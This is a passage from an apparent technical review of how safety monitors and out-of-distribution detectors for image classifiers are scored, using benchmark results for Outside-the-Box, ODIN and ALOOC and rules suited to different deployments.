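If the monitor is meant to catch the classifier's errors, its training should change too. Outside-the-Box draws the smallest box that contains the embeddings of a class's training images. Suppose the sevens lie between 8 and 12 in one dimension, except for one at 2 that the classifier gets wrong. The box then stretches from 2 to 12, and a shirt at 5 falls inside it. ResNet-34 misclassified only 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but Guérin and colleagues found that such images were often outliers. Leaving them out takes almost no extra work, and it raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%. The share of justified alarms stayed at 68% after rounding, although their test detected a slight drop.

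Scoring by errors has a practical weakness near the crash degree. If a classifier reads a "7" correctly at a blur of 1.4 and misreads it at 1.5, the ideal monitor must accept the first image and reject the second, though they look almost the same. A score that measures only how unusual an image looks could not separate them. The rule is still useful for counting a monitor's mistakes, but nobody should expect a perfect result. It also counts an image as in scope when the classifier guesses right, even if the classifier would misread a slightly different image.

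### A 2021 benchmark that scored both

Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, gave each decision two verdicts. For an altered image of a known class they are:

| Monitor | Classifier | As detection of unusual images | As prevention of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Right | Correct | Needless alarm |
| Alarm | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
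| No alarm | Right | Missed | Correct |
| No alarm | Wrong | Missed | Missed |

An alarm on a new class always counts as correct. The tests covered three monitors on LeNet, a small network, with 79 sets of images based on CIFAR-10 and two collections of traffic signs. The monitors were Outside-the-Box, ODIN and ALOOC, which reconstructs the image as a member of a known class and flags it if the error is large. The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a monitor that is always right, 0 for one no better than chance and −1 for one that is always wrong.

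According to the abstract, the monitors are no more accurate than a random one. Results varied widely between datasets. In heavy snow, ALOOC scored 0.81 on German traffic signs and −0.01 on CIFAR-10. In thick fog, it scored −0.28 on the signs and 0.47 on CIFAR-10. Outside-the-Box detected every rotated, snowy or foggy CIFAR-10 image, but only because it flagged every image, including the normal ones.

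They then measured the whole system on normal images alone. The table gives the correlation between its answers and the true labels:

| System | German traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| With ALOOC | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| With Outside-the-Box | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| With ODIN | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Every monitor made the system worse, because it cancelled more right answers than wrong ones. The choice of thresholds explains part of this. For ALOOC, Ferreira and colleagues set the threshold at the average reconstruction error of each class's training images. We would expect about half of all normal images to score above an average, and ALOOC flagged between 50% and 63% of normal images in the three tests with new classes. The result is therefore better evidence of what happens when a developer has to set a threshold from normal images alone, a step that AUROC leaves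 out. It is poor evidence that the scores contain no information.

The monitors also took about 96% of the total processing time. ODIN, the fastest, took 0.025 seconds per image on a laptop processor, compared with 0.0007 for the classifier. The classifier, LeNet, is a very small network, so the monitors' share would be lower with a larger one.

### Recent benchmarks still disagree

The absolute results in these benchmarks come from networks and detectors from 2024 or earlier, but researchers still disagree about whether a detector should flag altered images. In Kozyra and Reinert's 2026 tests, it should flag corrupted CIFAR-10 images, while *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task*, also from 2026, counts altered images as known. Existing detection scores did badly in both. These results are consistent, because a score can fail the first test by not separating altered images from clean ones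 and the second by confusing altered images with new classes.

Li and Shelhamer's 2026 comparison is stricter: it counts a corrupted image of a known class as a success only if the system both accepts it and classifies it correctly. This success rate and the share of unknown objects rejected are together more useful to an operator than an AUROC, because they show how many answers are usable and how many unknown objects the system accepts.

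### Matching the rule to the use

A program that sorts holiday photographs can sensibly accept blurred images, because a wrong label does little harm and an alarm on every dark or blurred picture would make the program useless. Accepting altered images may also be sensible for a medical classifier that has to work in several hospitals, like the X-ray classifier that Yang and colleagues trained. But a hospital installing such a classifier might reasonably want an alarm whenever images differ from the training data, until someone has checked the classifier's accuracy on the hospital's own machines.

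Flagging every shift is useful for camera maintenance. An operator wants to know that a lens is dirty even while the classifier still labels images correctly, because it may soon start making errors. For this purpose, the system should test batches of images and raise an alarm about the camera rather than reject each image.

When a machine acts on each answer, the number of wrong answers the monitor lets through matters most, so Guérin and colleagues' rule is the best basis for comparing monitors. The rule also measures the workload when a person reviews each alarm, since every rejected correct answer wastes the reviewer's time.

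Safety assurance can require more than a correct answer. Suppose a classifier trained on daytime images runs at night, one of the cases in Hodge and colleagues' 2025 review. Engineers rely on tests under stated conditions to argue that a system is safe. If nobody has tested the classifier at night, a correct answer on one night image is little evidence that it will classify the next one correctly, so an alarm is reasonable even when the answer is right. Once the engineers have tested the classifier at night and found it accurate enough, the monitor should accept night images. Whether to accept an image then depends on the tested conditions, which engineers can write down in advance, rather than on whether the classifier gets that image right.

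A separate category for transformed images is useful only if the system handles them differently, as InputReflector does. A test of such a system should count how many answers are correct after repair and how many images of unknown objects reach the repair step.

Researchers could make their results usable under any of these rules by publishing five rejection rates instead of one score. For the first detector in the worked example, the rates are 2% for normal images that the classifier gets right and 60% for those it gets wrong, 53% for blurred images that it gets right and 95% for those it gets wrong, and 90% for OOD images. From these rates, the classifier's accuracy and the expected mix of images, a developer can calculate how many errors a particular system would miss and how many needless alarms it would raise. OpenOOD's full-spectrum AUROC merges the first four groups, and BROAD's test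 for errors omits the blurred images that the classifier gets right.
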